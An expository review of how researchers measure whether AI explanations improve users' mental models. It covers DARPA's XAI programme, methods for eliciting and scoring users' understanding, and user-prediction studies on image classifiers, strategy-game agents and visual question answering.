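# Measuring whether AI explanations improve users' mental models of the system

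## What DARPA asked researchers to measure

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that builds AI systems that can explain their outputs to people. Early AI programs reasoned in logical steps, which a user who doubted an answer could read. Systems that learn from data don't leave a readable record like this, so researchers have to construct explanations for them. An explanation can be a sentence, a comparable past case or a saliency map, which is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected the system's output. For example, if a system labels a photograph "cat" mainly because of the ears and whiskers, the map colours those parts. Explanations are meant to improve the user's mental model, which is what the user believes about how the system works, what it will do and where it fails.

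An explanation can satisfy a user and still leave them with a wrong understanding of the system. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify a series of curves, each overlaid with a heatmap marking the part that supposedly determined the classification. Some participants saw heatmaps aligned with the correct part. For others, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 70% or 55% of it overlapped the correct part. The 70% group predicted the AI's answers correctly 54% of the time and the 55% group 53%, when guessing would have given 50%. Yet 40% and 37% of these groups, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI works.

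Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found a similar gap using explanations that contained no new information. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. One group read empty ("placebic") explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". Another read actual reasons, such as that someone with a long lifespan should wait and collect larger monthly payments. A third group read no explanations. On a later test without help, people who had read reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, against 3.05 for the placebic group, yet the two groups were equally satisfied with their AI assistant. Satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to what participants had learned. The test covered benefits rather than how the assistant worked, so the study is better evidence about satisfaction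 than about mental models of AI.

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, use the usual term, explanation satisfaction, for the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They also argue that explanation is an interaction and "not a property of statements", because what explains something to a person depends on what that person already knows and is trying to do. If they are right, inspecting an explanation is not enough to judge whether it works, and researchers also have to test the person who received it.

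### The 2016 call and its five classes of measure

Two years earlier, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had committed to testing users. In August 2016 it published a call for proposals (DARPA-BAA-16-53) for a four-year research programme. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) focuses on end users who depend on a system's output and need to know the rationale for it. Examples include an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate, and a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions. Both have to judge the system before they know whether it is right, and a wrong mental model can lead them to judge it badly.

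The programme's manager, David Gunning, briefed would-be bidders the next day. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) set out five classes of measure for how effective an explanation is.

| Class of measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and how useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | What users understand about the system and can predict about it |
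| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves users' decisions and work; also artificial tasks that diagnose their understanding |
| Trust assessment | Whether users go on to trust and use the system appropriately |
| Correctability | Whether users can identify and correct the system's errors |

Gunning marked correctability as "extra credit", and DARPA's call acknowledged that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine learning systems of the time. The classes of measure overlap. For example, a decision task designed only to diagnose understanding is classed as task performance, although it effectively tests the user's mental model.

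The slide lists five short phrases under "mental model" and gives no sample questions. The briefing's example helps show what testing each one would involve. In it, an analyst is searching video with a system that has picked out a clip of two trucks performing a loading activity.

"Understanding individual decisions" concerns a single output. A researcher could replay the clip and ask, "Why did the system call this loading rather than parking?" To grade the answer, the researcher has to know what in the clip led the system to choose that label, which is seldom certain with a deep neural network. Baer and colleagues invented both the data and the AI, so they knew the true reason for every decision.

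One way to measure "understanding the overall model" is to ask users to describe "the major components or steps" of the software, as Hoffman and colleagues suggest. An analyst might answer that the system first finds vehicles and then looks for people moving between them, and the researcher could compare that account with an expert's.

The third phrase is "strength/weakness assessment". Hoffman and colleagues suggest asking users to imagine circumstances in which the system might give wrong answers or make bad decisions. The analyst could be asked, "Will it miss more loading at night or in heavy rain?" Researchers can mark the answer against the system's record on night and rain footage, without needing a theory of its inner workings.

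To measure "'What will it do' prediction", the researcher plays a new clip with the system's label hidden and asks the user what the system will call it. Answers are even easier to mark, because the correct answer is whatever label the system gave, even if that label was wrong. This partly explains why prediction later became the common proxy for the whole mental model.

"'How do I intervene' prediction" is the hardest of the five to interpret, and the slide does not define it. It most naturally means that users predict how their own action will affect the system. This suits the operator better than the analyst. An operator might be asked, "The aircraft keeps circling a site you want it to leave. Which change to its orders will move it on?" To test the answer properly, the researcher needs to be able to rerun the system with the user's change.

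A user can do well on one item and badly on another. An analyst who has noticed that the system labels every pair of trucks as loading will predict its output well but may not know why it applies that label. Someone who can describe the design accurately may still mispredict the output for half the clips. DARPA gave the five items no weights and no rule for combining them. Gunning and Aha's 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, reprinted all five, but its summary table reduces the mental-model measure to the user's understanding of the system and ability to predict its behaviour in new situations. That wording omits intervention and any explicit mention of weaknesses.

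### A measure left open

DARPA put off deciding how to score any of this. It called measuring the effectiveness of explanations "a research challenge in its own right" and left much of the work to the bidders. In Phase 1, which would last 18 months, each funded team would bring its own test problem and propose its own way of measuring results. Meanwhile, a government evaluator would work with the teams on common test problems and metrics. Phase 2, which would last 30 months, would test the teams' systems on those common problems in data analytics, as in the analyst's case, and autonomy, as in the operator's.

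The evaluator was also to run existing machine learning methods behind a basic user interface, as a baseline. Without a baseline, a high score on a test of understanding is little evidence that explanations helped, since people may predict an easy system well without them. By 2019 the evaluation plan that Gunning and Aha describe had four conditions: the new system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a conventional system that explains nothing. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing the new system with the conventional one also includes any difference in how well the two systems do the job.

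DARPA expected testing at three levels. Developers could run automated checks as often as they liked. They could also test their explanations, perhaps monthly, on paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Intensive studies, in which people did more complex work with the system, would take place once a year.

### The assumed chain from explanation to performance

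DARPA funded one team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to supply the psychology alongside the teams that built systems. As part of that work, Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and Jordan Litman wrote *Metrics for Explainable AI*, which became the programme's main guide to measurement. The paper centres on a diagram of how explaining is supposed to work. Instruction gives the user a first mental model, and experience with the system and its explanations refines it. The hypothesis is that good, satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model, which leads to better performance and appropriate trust. Each stage has its own test: a checklist on which independent judges rate the explanation, a satisfaction scale for users, elicitation (any procedure that gets users to express their mental model), and a measure of how well user and system perform together.

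If every link in the chain holds, a researcher can measure at whichever point is easiest. Hoffman and colleagues propose that if researchers elicit the mental models of 10 to 12 representative participants and find that those with better models also perform better, later studies might use performance alone as a surrogate for the mental model. They add that the link between the two "is not to be taken for granted", and cite 1984 work by Berry and Broadbent in which people ran a simulated industrial process well while their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

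The revised paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), keeps the diagram as a map of where to take measurements but calls it "deficient" as a psychological model. It also adds a caution that people may say they feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. The Social Security experiment likewise suggests that satisfaction is a weak guide to the quality of a mental model. An accurate explanation does not guarantee a good mental model either. Baer and colleagues showed 51 people perfectly placed heatmaps; 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, and many of the other 28 were close to guessing. Researchers therefore have to measure the mental model itself, whatever the satisfaction scale shows.

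### What became of the plan

Work began in May 2017 with eleven teams building systems and the one psychology team. That November, DARPA still planned to use common problems. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed candidates that included answering questions about images, recognising activities in video, strategy games and vehicle control. DARPA then dropped the common problems. In a 2021 retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, the programme's managers and the head of its evaluation team explain that it had come to seem more valuable to explore a variety of approaches across many domains. The teams' first test problems already ranged from spotting pedestrians and labelling cooking videos to Atari games and simulated drone flights.

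The evaluator, the US Naval Research Laboratory, had no shared test to administer, so it graded the studies instead. For the final year it developed an explanation scoring system, which rates the design of a user study based on its task, domain, explanations, interface, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score means that a study was designed well enough to show whether an explanation worked, not that the explanation did work, so the scores could not replace the comparison that DARPA had first planned.

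The psychology team's own assignment was to build a computational model that would predict how effective a given explanation would be. The retrospective describes this as "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, which name the stages of explaining and help researchers design studies but do not predict results.

Even so, about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, some 1,900 guided by a researcher and 10,800 on their own. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 slide presentation by Turek, Gunning's successor as manager, gives the same figures and the main lessons: users prefer systems that explain their decisions, explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and the effort of interpreting them can get in the way of the task. These lessons describe the direction of the effects but don't include an overall estimate of how much an explanation improves a user's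 mental model.

No such estimate exists, in large part because of the decision to drop common problems. Suppose users of one team's pedestrian detector correctly predict 80% of its outputs, and users of another team's game-playing agent predict 60%. The first team may have better explanations, but its detector may also be easier to predict, its participants more careful, or its questions simpler. The two studies provide no way to separate these possibilities. Researchers therefore cannot sensibly pool the 12,700 participants into one result or rank the eleven systems by what their users learned. The comparisons within each study, between people who saw explanations and people who did not, are still useful.

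No single test could evaluate both a drone controller and a video classifier, and a fixed test encourages teams to design their systems for it, a risk noted in the call. But five teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both, so one shared problem in each area would have allowed at least a partial ranking.

The field has not recovered from this loss. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluation, Stumpf, Teso and Daly write that explanation methods are still hard to compare without more standard practice. One participant had counted nearly 250 properties that researchers have proposed for judging explanations, across 160 publications. Most published work is never tested with users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability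 and interpretability and found that 128 of them (0.7%) included some form of human study. Their keyword search will have missed some studies, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only about 7%.

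## Asking users to describe the system

Researchers who test users can begin by asking them to describe the system. Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for eliciting users' mental models. One is the prediction task. In the other ten, users describe the system or judge someone else's description of it, by talking, sorting or choosing, drawing, or criticising.

### The methods

In a think-aloud task, users say what they are thinking while they use the system, and the researcher may interrupt with questions. In retrospection, they describe their reasoning afterwards, sometimes while watching a replay of what they did. A structured interview adds prepared questions, and in teach-back the user explains the system to the researcher. The video analyst from DARPA's briefing might say, "It always says 'loading' when there are two trucks", a belief the researcher might never have thought to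 ask about. Users' comments can provide rich evidence, but they take a long time to transcribe and analyse, and interviews also depend on the interviewer's skill.

Researchers use the same methods with language models. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), five people aged 24 to 66 thought aloud while judging claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. A sample of five can reveal misconceptions but not how common they are. A language model can also conduct the interviews, which makes larger samples easier. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI interviewer that questions users right after they chat with another model and follows up on their answers. Its questions are mostly about how well the chatbot performed, so researchers studying mental models would have to write different ones.

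Sorting and choosing tasks produce data that is easier to score. In card sorting, users group concepts by similarity, so a user might put "parking" next to "loading". This shows which concepts the user thinks are alike, but little about what they think the software does with them. In the nearest-neighbour task, users pick the explanation or diagram closest to what they believe, but they may recognise a good explanation without being able to give one.

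Asking users to draw a diagram reveals more of their mental model. Users write down concepts and join them with labelled arrows, which can express any relation, including cause and effect. The main drawback is that diagrams take time to make.

Users can also criticise someone else's explanation. In the glitch detector task, they look for errors the researcher has planted. In ShadowBox, they compare their understanding with an expert's. A short version, ShadowBox Lite, has them list what is good and bad about an explanation and then read an expert's list. Criticism can expose oversimplified beliefs quickly, but it covers only what the explanation brings up. People may also defend a simplified belief with "knowledge shields", arguments for dismissing evidence against it.

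In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited mental models of AI systems. They found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any view of what a mental model is. In a workshop proposal, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that results are difficult to compare because the methods rest on different assumptions. For example, a card sort represents a mental model as a set of similarities, while an interview can represent it as a causal story.

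### Scoring a description against an expert's

Hoffman and colleagues illustrate scoring with the ShadowBox Lite question "How does a car's cruise control work?" In the expert's answer, a control unit detects the drive shaft's rotation from a magnet mounted on the shaft and calculates the car's speed. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage, and the cruise control adjusts the engine speed until it disengages.

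The user in the example agrees that the unit needs the car's speed as input and has to control the throttle, but finds the explanation too technical and doubts that cruise control detects the engine speed. The expert never claimed that it does. The objection suggests that the user misread the explanation, not that they misunderstand cruise control. A careless scorer could easily mark it as an error.

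Researchers score such answers by breaking them into concepts, relations and propositions (statements that link concepts). The expert's answer contains ten concepts (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as "the magnet is mounted on the drive shaft"). The user's score is the share of these items that also appear in the user's answer.

This share is not enough on its own. Take an invented user, Ana, who makes five statements about the same car:

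1. The control unit calculates the car's speed.
2. The control unit controls an electric motor.
3. The motor moves the accelerator linkage.
4. The control unit reads speed limits from road signs.
5. Pressing the brake pedal turns the cruise control off.

The first three match propositions in the expert's answer, which gives two scores:

- **Completeness:** 3 of the expert's 6 propositions, or 50%.
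- **Correctness:** 3 of Ana's 5 propositions, or 60%.

A second invented user, Ben, makes only the first three statements. He also scores 50% for completeness, but 100% for correctness. Scoring only completeness would rate the two users equally and ignore Ana's belief about road signs, which could lead her to speed. *Position* (Dodge and Burnett, 2020) draws the same distinction for explanations, between telling "the whole truth" and telling "nothing but the truth".

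Matching can also mark a correct proposition as wrong because the expert left it out. If Ana is right about the brake pedal, her true correctness is 80%, so the 60% is only a minimum. The count also gives every proposition equal weight, although a driver doesn't need to know about the magnet.

### What users think they know

People tend to overestimate how well they could describe a mechanism, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises experiments on this illusion by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms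 than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

Users who rate their understanding of an AI system before describing it will therefore probably give higher ratings than users who rate it afterwards. AI may also make the illusion of understanding worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they "know" whatever they could easily get by asking an AI.

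The wording of the question matters too. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker and asks, "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a user asked "How does this chatbot work?" may explain how to phrase requests. A researcher interested in the mechanism could instead ask, "What happens between your request and its reply?"

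Knowing how a system works can affect how people use it. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI writing assistant. Half received a functional description of the assistant (how it behaves) and half a structural one (how it works internally). Of the suggestions the functional group accepted, 22% contained grammatical errors, compared with 11% for the structural group. This is a reason to ask users how a system works as well as how it behaves, even though answers about how it works are harder to score.

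### Structured questions in a strategy game

Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot report everything they understand, but argue that guided questions can draw out much of it. *Measures for explainable AI* cites studies by a DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University as compelling evidence for this approach. The team built a game in StarCraft II in which two AI players buy troops that march down two lanes and attack the opponent's bases. The participants knew strategy games but had not studied AI.

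In an earlier experiment with 124 people, the team found that none of several kinds of explanation was clearly best. It suspected that people struggle to form a coherent mental model of an AI that has no coherent model itself. The new agent therefore planned ahead. Before each purchase, it predicted the opponent's reply and the resulting state of the game, then repeated the process from that state.

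In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) showed 11 people a tree diagram of these predictions. Another 11 saw only the agent's possible purchases and their estimated values, which is all an agent without planning could show. Both groups watched the same agent, so differences in play could not affect the comparison. The researchers then counted "explanation-informed" statements, which were remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation and not just on the game or guesswork.

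| Type of statement | Planning shown | Planning hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: reports what the explanation shows | 23 | 7 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion from it | 16 | 9 |
| Bug report: identifies a flaw or a confusing point | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 20 |

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, the team's summary of its research, reports that 10 of the 11 people who saw the planning made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 who did not see it. The difference therefore did not come from one or two talkative people.

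However, the count measures how much people used the explanation, not whether they were right, and the tree gave them more to talk about. In one remark that counted as an inference, a participant said the agent was working out how to win in the fewest rounds, although the agent looked only two states ahead. In a separate think-aloud study with 11 people, Dodge and colleagues noticed that several felt certain about long-term plans that the diagrams could not have shown.

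The bug reports are better evidence of understanding, because a researcher can check them. People who saw the planning identified specific predictions that failed, such as when the agent expected an attack in one lane but it came in the other. In all four reports from the other group, people disagreed with the agent's strategy.

### After-Action Review for AI

Both groups answered questions from After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), which the team adapted from a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. It has seven steps:

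1. A facilitator explains the situation and the rules of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. After watching, the reviewer says what did happen.
5. The reviewer says why it happened and studies the agent's explanation.
6. The reviewer says what they would change about the agent's decisions.
7. At the end, the reviewer sums up what they learned from all the decisions.

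Steps 3 to 6 repeat throughout the game. In the think-aloud study, the wording of each question strongly influenced the answers. When the facilitator asked what should happen next, 71 of the 122 coded remarks were about what could happen. When the facilitator asked what to change, 56 of 114 were about how to get a different result. The researchers see the resulting variety of answers as a strength. But because wording affects the answers, an interview without a "why" question may reveal few beliefs about causes, even in users who have them.

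*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) then tested the process in a controlled experiment that asked 65 people to find ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. One flaw was a prediction that a building would produce two units in a round, when the rules allow only one. Everyone saw the same explanations, but 33 people worked through them with AAR/AI and 32 without it.

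| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten flaws found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that identified one of the ten) | 18% | 12% |

Recall corresponds to completeness in the cruise-control example, and precision corresponds to correctness. People who report more problems usually find more flaws but also raise more false alarms. Here precision rose along with recall, so the AAR/AI group was not just guessing more often.

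Both groups still missed most of the flaws, even though the researchers had exaggerated some that people in pilot sessions rarely noticed. The two-hour sessions were probably too short. The AAR/AI group spent more time on the task, which may account for part of its advantage. The AAR/AI process combined several aids, including questions about why the agent acted as it did, a fixed way of working through the explanation and the option to label each flaw, so it is unclear from the experiment which of them helped.

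The same explanations became more useful to users when a set of questions came with them. This complicates research, because asking people to explain a system changes the understanding that researchers are trying to measure. Hoffman and colleagues cite other evidence that self-explanation improves learning, so a person who has just answered a long series of questions may understand the system better than an ordinary user would. Asking every group the same questions keeps the comparison fair, but everyone's scores may still be higher than they would be in normal use.

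### Turning answers into data

Dodge and Burnett note that many of the listed methods are essentially qualitative, so someone has to turn words into numbers. Khanna and colleagues awarded up to one point for locating a flaw and one for describing it. Two researchers independently scored 20% of the material and reached 80.6% agreement on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes both assigned by the number either assigned. This kind of check can reveal vague scoring rules, but the researchers then split up the remaining 80%, so only one of them scored each part of it. The index also doesn't account for agreement by chance.

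Language models can now do much of this work. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing Test, GPT-4o coded which features of language people mentioned in their written explanations. To check its coding, two experimenters coded 379 of the explanations, a tenth of the total. Agreement with the model was 0.833 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. But the experimenters had used the same explanations to refine the model's instructions, so agreement on new ones could be lower.

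Automated scores can also agree well with human scores overall but still be biased against some users. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) reports this problem in physics education. Users of an AI system who have a sound mental model but struggle to put it into words could be scored too low in the same way. Researchers can check for this by comparing human and automated scores separately for fluent and less fluent users.

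### When no expert account exists

Even if researchers code users' descriptions perfectly, they still need a correct description of the system to compare them with. An engineer can write one for cruise control, but perhaps nobody can write one for a large neural network.

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by studying small systems whose workings they know. The Oregon State team says that its agent's search tree completely captures the rationale for each decision. But the tree ends in estimated chances of winning, which come from a neural network. The diagram did not explain these estimates, and one participant asked, "Where does the % come from?" Results from a small system also may not apply to a much larger one.

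Khanna and colleagues instead scored users on whether they found specific flaws. A prediction that breaks the rules of the game is wrong whatever happened inside the network, so the researchers did not need a complete account of how the agent worked. But their list of ten flaws may have left out others, and a reviewer who reported a real flaw that was not on it received a lower precision score.

Researchers can check some beliefs about language models in the same way. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of what version-control software should leave out of a project's shared history. If that belief is wrong, the user may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. A researcher can test the belief by adding a harmless file to the list and seeing whether the agent reads it.

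## Asking users to predict the system

In a prediction task, users predict either the system's exact output or only whether it will be right, and researchers mark their answers against what the system did. The task needs no expert account, and marking is fast, which allows large samples. One study below collected 28,000 predictions from 280 people. These advantages made prediction the usual substitute for measuring the whole mental model, although "what will it do" was only one of DARPA's five items.

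Hoffman and colleagues call the task a "quick window" into mental models and set three conditions for using it. Users should rate their confidence in each prediction, because a lucky guess scores the same as a prediction based on knowledge. They should also write down their reasons. *How to Answer Why* (2020) points out that the number of correct predictions cannot show which mistaken belief caused the wrong ones. For example, a user may not know that a medical system takes account of the time of day because meals affect blood sugar. That user will mispredict some cases, but the score alone won't show why. Lastly, researchers need a clear rationale for their choice of test cases.

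*Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a task that follows this advice. Participants predicted whether a classifier would label each of eight inputs forged or authentic, rated their confidence on a seven-point scale and justified every answer in their own words. The classifier had labelled four inputs each way, so a participant who always answered "forged" would score only 50%. A set with balanced labels can still contain unequal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications, and that proportion can determine whether an explanation appears to work.

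### Fidelity, sensitivity and specificity

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the user's prediction matches what the system did, whether or not the system was correct. If the system labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole", a user who predicted "barn" is counted as wrong.

Sensitivity is fidelity on the cases the system gets right, and specificity is fidelity on the cases it gets wrong. If p is the share of test cases the system gets right, then:

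fidelity = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

Suppose a system is right on 80% of the test cases, and a user has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 30%. Fidelity is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, even though the user failed to foresee 70% of the system's errors.

### Two studies of visual question answering

A visual question answering system gives short answers to questions about a photograph, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested whether 280 Mechanical Turk workers could predict one such system, nicknamed Vicki. Vicki chose among 1,000 possible answers and had habits a person could learn. For example, when asked for the colour of a small object, it might give the dominant colour in the picture, even if the object wasn't there.

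Each worker saw one question paired with 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly (failure prediction), and others predicted its exact answer. After each prediction in training, some workers also received feedback on how Vicki had done.

| | Failure prediction | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple guessing rule | 58.29% | 31.43% |
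| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | about 76% | 51.11% |

The guessing rule for failure prediction is to say "correct" every time, and the rule for predicting exact answers is to give Vicki's most common answer to that question. Workers without feedback did worse than the second rule because they couldn't know Vicki's most common answers. Workers with feedback beat it by almost 20 percentage points, so they had learned more than the most common answer to each question.

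The researchers also tried three explanations: a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), a map of the image regions and question words that it weighted most, and a Grad-CAM saliency map. None made a statistically significant difference, including when workers also had feedback, when they saw explanations only in the test, and when they saw them only in training.

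Workers probably could not have learned much from the bar chart. A program trained on the same five confidence values predicted whether Vicki would fail with only 61.43% accuracy, barely better than always saying "correct". The saliency maps were more informative. A program that combined them with the wording of the question reached 73.14%, but it learned from two-thirds of a large dataset, while each worker had 50 examples. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there. The study also divided its workers among two tasks and many combinations of feedback and explanation, so it could have missed a small benefit from explanations. It is stronger evidence that explanations did not help nearly as much as feedback than that they did not help at all.

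Chandrasekaran and colleagues list DARPA among their funders but do not name the XAI programme. One of them, Devi Parikh, also belonged to an XAI team that worked on visual question answering. The DARPA money may well have come through that team, but the acknowledgement is not enough to confirm it. The team's retrospective, *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), reports "limited positive effects" from explanations that users could only look at.

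*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), which the XAI programme definitely funded, reached a more favourable result. Its 90 participants made 10,513 predictions of whether a system would answer correctly. One group of 15 saw no explanations, and five other groups of 15 saw different kinds. All five explanation groups predicted more accurately than the group without explanations. The gain was statistically significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). These p-values indicate how surprising the differences would be if explanations had no effect, not how large the differences were.

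Several features of the designs could account for the clash.

| | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Alipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One per worker, from a set of seven | Varied, from 3,969 image-question pairs |
| Explanations | Confidence chart and two kinds of map | Maps, labelled objects, relations between objects, and sentences |
| Feedback | During training, for some groups | After every prediction |
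| Analysis | All test cases together | Right and wrong answers also analysed separately |

The variety of questions seems the most likely cause. Someone who has watched Vicki answer "Is it raining?" 50 times knows that it usually answers "no", and a map adds little to that. When the question changes each time, users can't rely on knowing one habit, so information about the specific case is more useful. Alipour and colleagues also left out yes/no and counting questions, where a system's habits are easiest to learn, and their explanations were richer because they drew on image descriptions written by people. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so this is conjecture.

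The evidence for the favourable result is also weaker than it appears from the p-values, because Alipour and colleagues used a test that treats each prediction as independent, and predictions by the same person tend to be similar. People in the control group got more practice, averaging about 275 predictions in sessions of up to an hour, against 56 for those who saw every kind of explanation. This should have favoured the control group, although haste or boredom could have cancelled the advantage.

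### When a map misleads

The kind of explanation also matters. In *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019), another SRI team had 69 workers play 1,469 rounds of a game in which they questioned a system to work out which image it had secretly picked. Players had to judge which answers to believe. Attention maps, which highlight the image regions a system weights most, had no significant effect on their own. Players won 71% of games when they saw the system's answers to related questions, against 65% when the same group played without them. Unlike an attention map, an answer to a related question can expose an inconsistency in the system's answers.

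An attention map can even make an error harder to predict. If the question is "What is the man holding?" and the map highlights the man's hands, the user may expect a correct answer, but the system can attend to the right region and still misidentify the object. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) found in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* that attention maps often misled users in this way. They proposed "error maps", which highlight regions where the system is prone to err, and reported that these helped users judge its correctness better than the baselines did, by an expected 30%.

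Users don't necessarily notice when an explanation misleads them. Alipour and colleagues asked participants to rate how helpful each explanation was before they learned whether the system was right. Higher ratings were associated with better predictions when the system was right, but with worse predictions when it was wrong.

### Belief projection and Bayesian Teaching

People who know little about a system may assume that it will answer as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues call this belief projection in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). They showed each of 631 people 150 photographs and asked which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The classifier had labelled 50 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and participants received no feedback.

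Someone who relied entirely on belief projection, always recognising the object and expecting the classifier to agree, would have a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 0% and a fidelity of 33%. Someone who guessed would score 50% on all three. The 76 people in the control group had a sensitivity of 85.26% and a specificity of 32.54%, which is much closer to belief projection, although their fidelity of 49.83% was about what guessing would produce. When a photograph showed easily recognised categories, people predicted the classifier better if it was right and worse if it was wrong, which is further evidence of belief projection.

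Bayesian Teaching is a way of choosing explanations by simulating the person who will receive them. Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a barn "flagpole". The method considers many sets of four training images, two of flagpoles and two of barns, and asks how likely a simulated learner who saw each set would be to label the picture "flagpole". For a given set, that probability is:

F ÷ (F + B)

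Here F measures how well the picture fits with the two flagpoles and B how well it fits with the two barns. If F is four times B, the probability is 0.8. Yang and colleagues called a set "helpful" if it scored above 0.8. They made saliency maps on the same principle. They covered parts of the picture in 1,000 random ways and averaged the results, giving more weight to those that kept the classifier's label likely.

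The control group saw only the photograph and the two labels, while 66 others also saw helpful examples and saliency maps.

| | Control | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 49.83% | 55.04% |
| Sensitivity | 85.26% | 78.90% |
| Specificity | 32.54% | 43.98% |

Explanations helped people foresee errors but made them slightly worse at predicting correct labels. The maps raised specificity and lowered sensitivity in every group. A map that highlights an irrelevant object can alert people to a mistake, but it can also make them doubt a correct label. Examples made no significant difference on average, although helpful examples led to better predictions than random ones when the classifier was right.

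### How the choice of cases can reverse the result

The gain in fidelity depends on the fact that two-thirds of the test cases were errors. Yang and colleagues do not calculate what would happen with a different mix, but the formula above can be applied to their rates. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time:

- **Control:** 0.9 × 85.26% + 0.1 × 32.54% = about 80%.
- **Full explanation:** 0.9 × 78.90% + 0.1 × 43.98% = about 75%.

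The same explanations that raised fidelity by 5 points in the experiment would now lower it by almost 5. The two groups would score the same if the classifier were right about 64% of the time. Above that accuracy, the loss on correct labels outweighs the gain on errors. Someone who recognised every object and always expected the classifier to be right would score 90%, better than either group, despite being unable to foresee errors.

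This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same. They might not, because Yang and colleagues deliberately sampled very easy and very hard categories, and everyday errors could be easier or harder to spot. People might also suspect a classifier less if they knew it was usually right. Still, the example shows why Hoffman and colleagues want researchers to justify their choice of cases. A researcher who reports only fidelity could make the same explanation look good or bad by changing the mix of cases.

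Averaging sensitivity and specificity removes the effect of the mix. The control group averages 58.9% and the explanation group 61.4%, a gain of only 2.5 points. Explanations therefore made people more suspicious of the classifier in general, and only a little better at telling its errors from its correct labels. Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on the job. For an intelligence analyst, a missed error may be far worse than an unnecessary second look, in which case lower fidelity could be acceptable.

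### Predicting language models

The image studies date from 2018 to 2021 and tested systems that chose from fixed lists of labels or short answers, so their results are weak evidence about current AI. Another limitation is that most participants saw an explanation of the same case they were predicting. Researchers had generated that explanation from the system's output, so participants might have inferred the answer from it without learning anything that would help them predict the next case.

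Studies of language models usually avoid this problem by testing counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's answer to a changed version of a question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual comparison. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, first without the model's explanation and then with it, and any improvement in accuracy measures what the explanation contributed.

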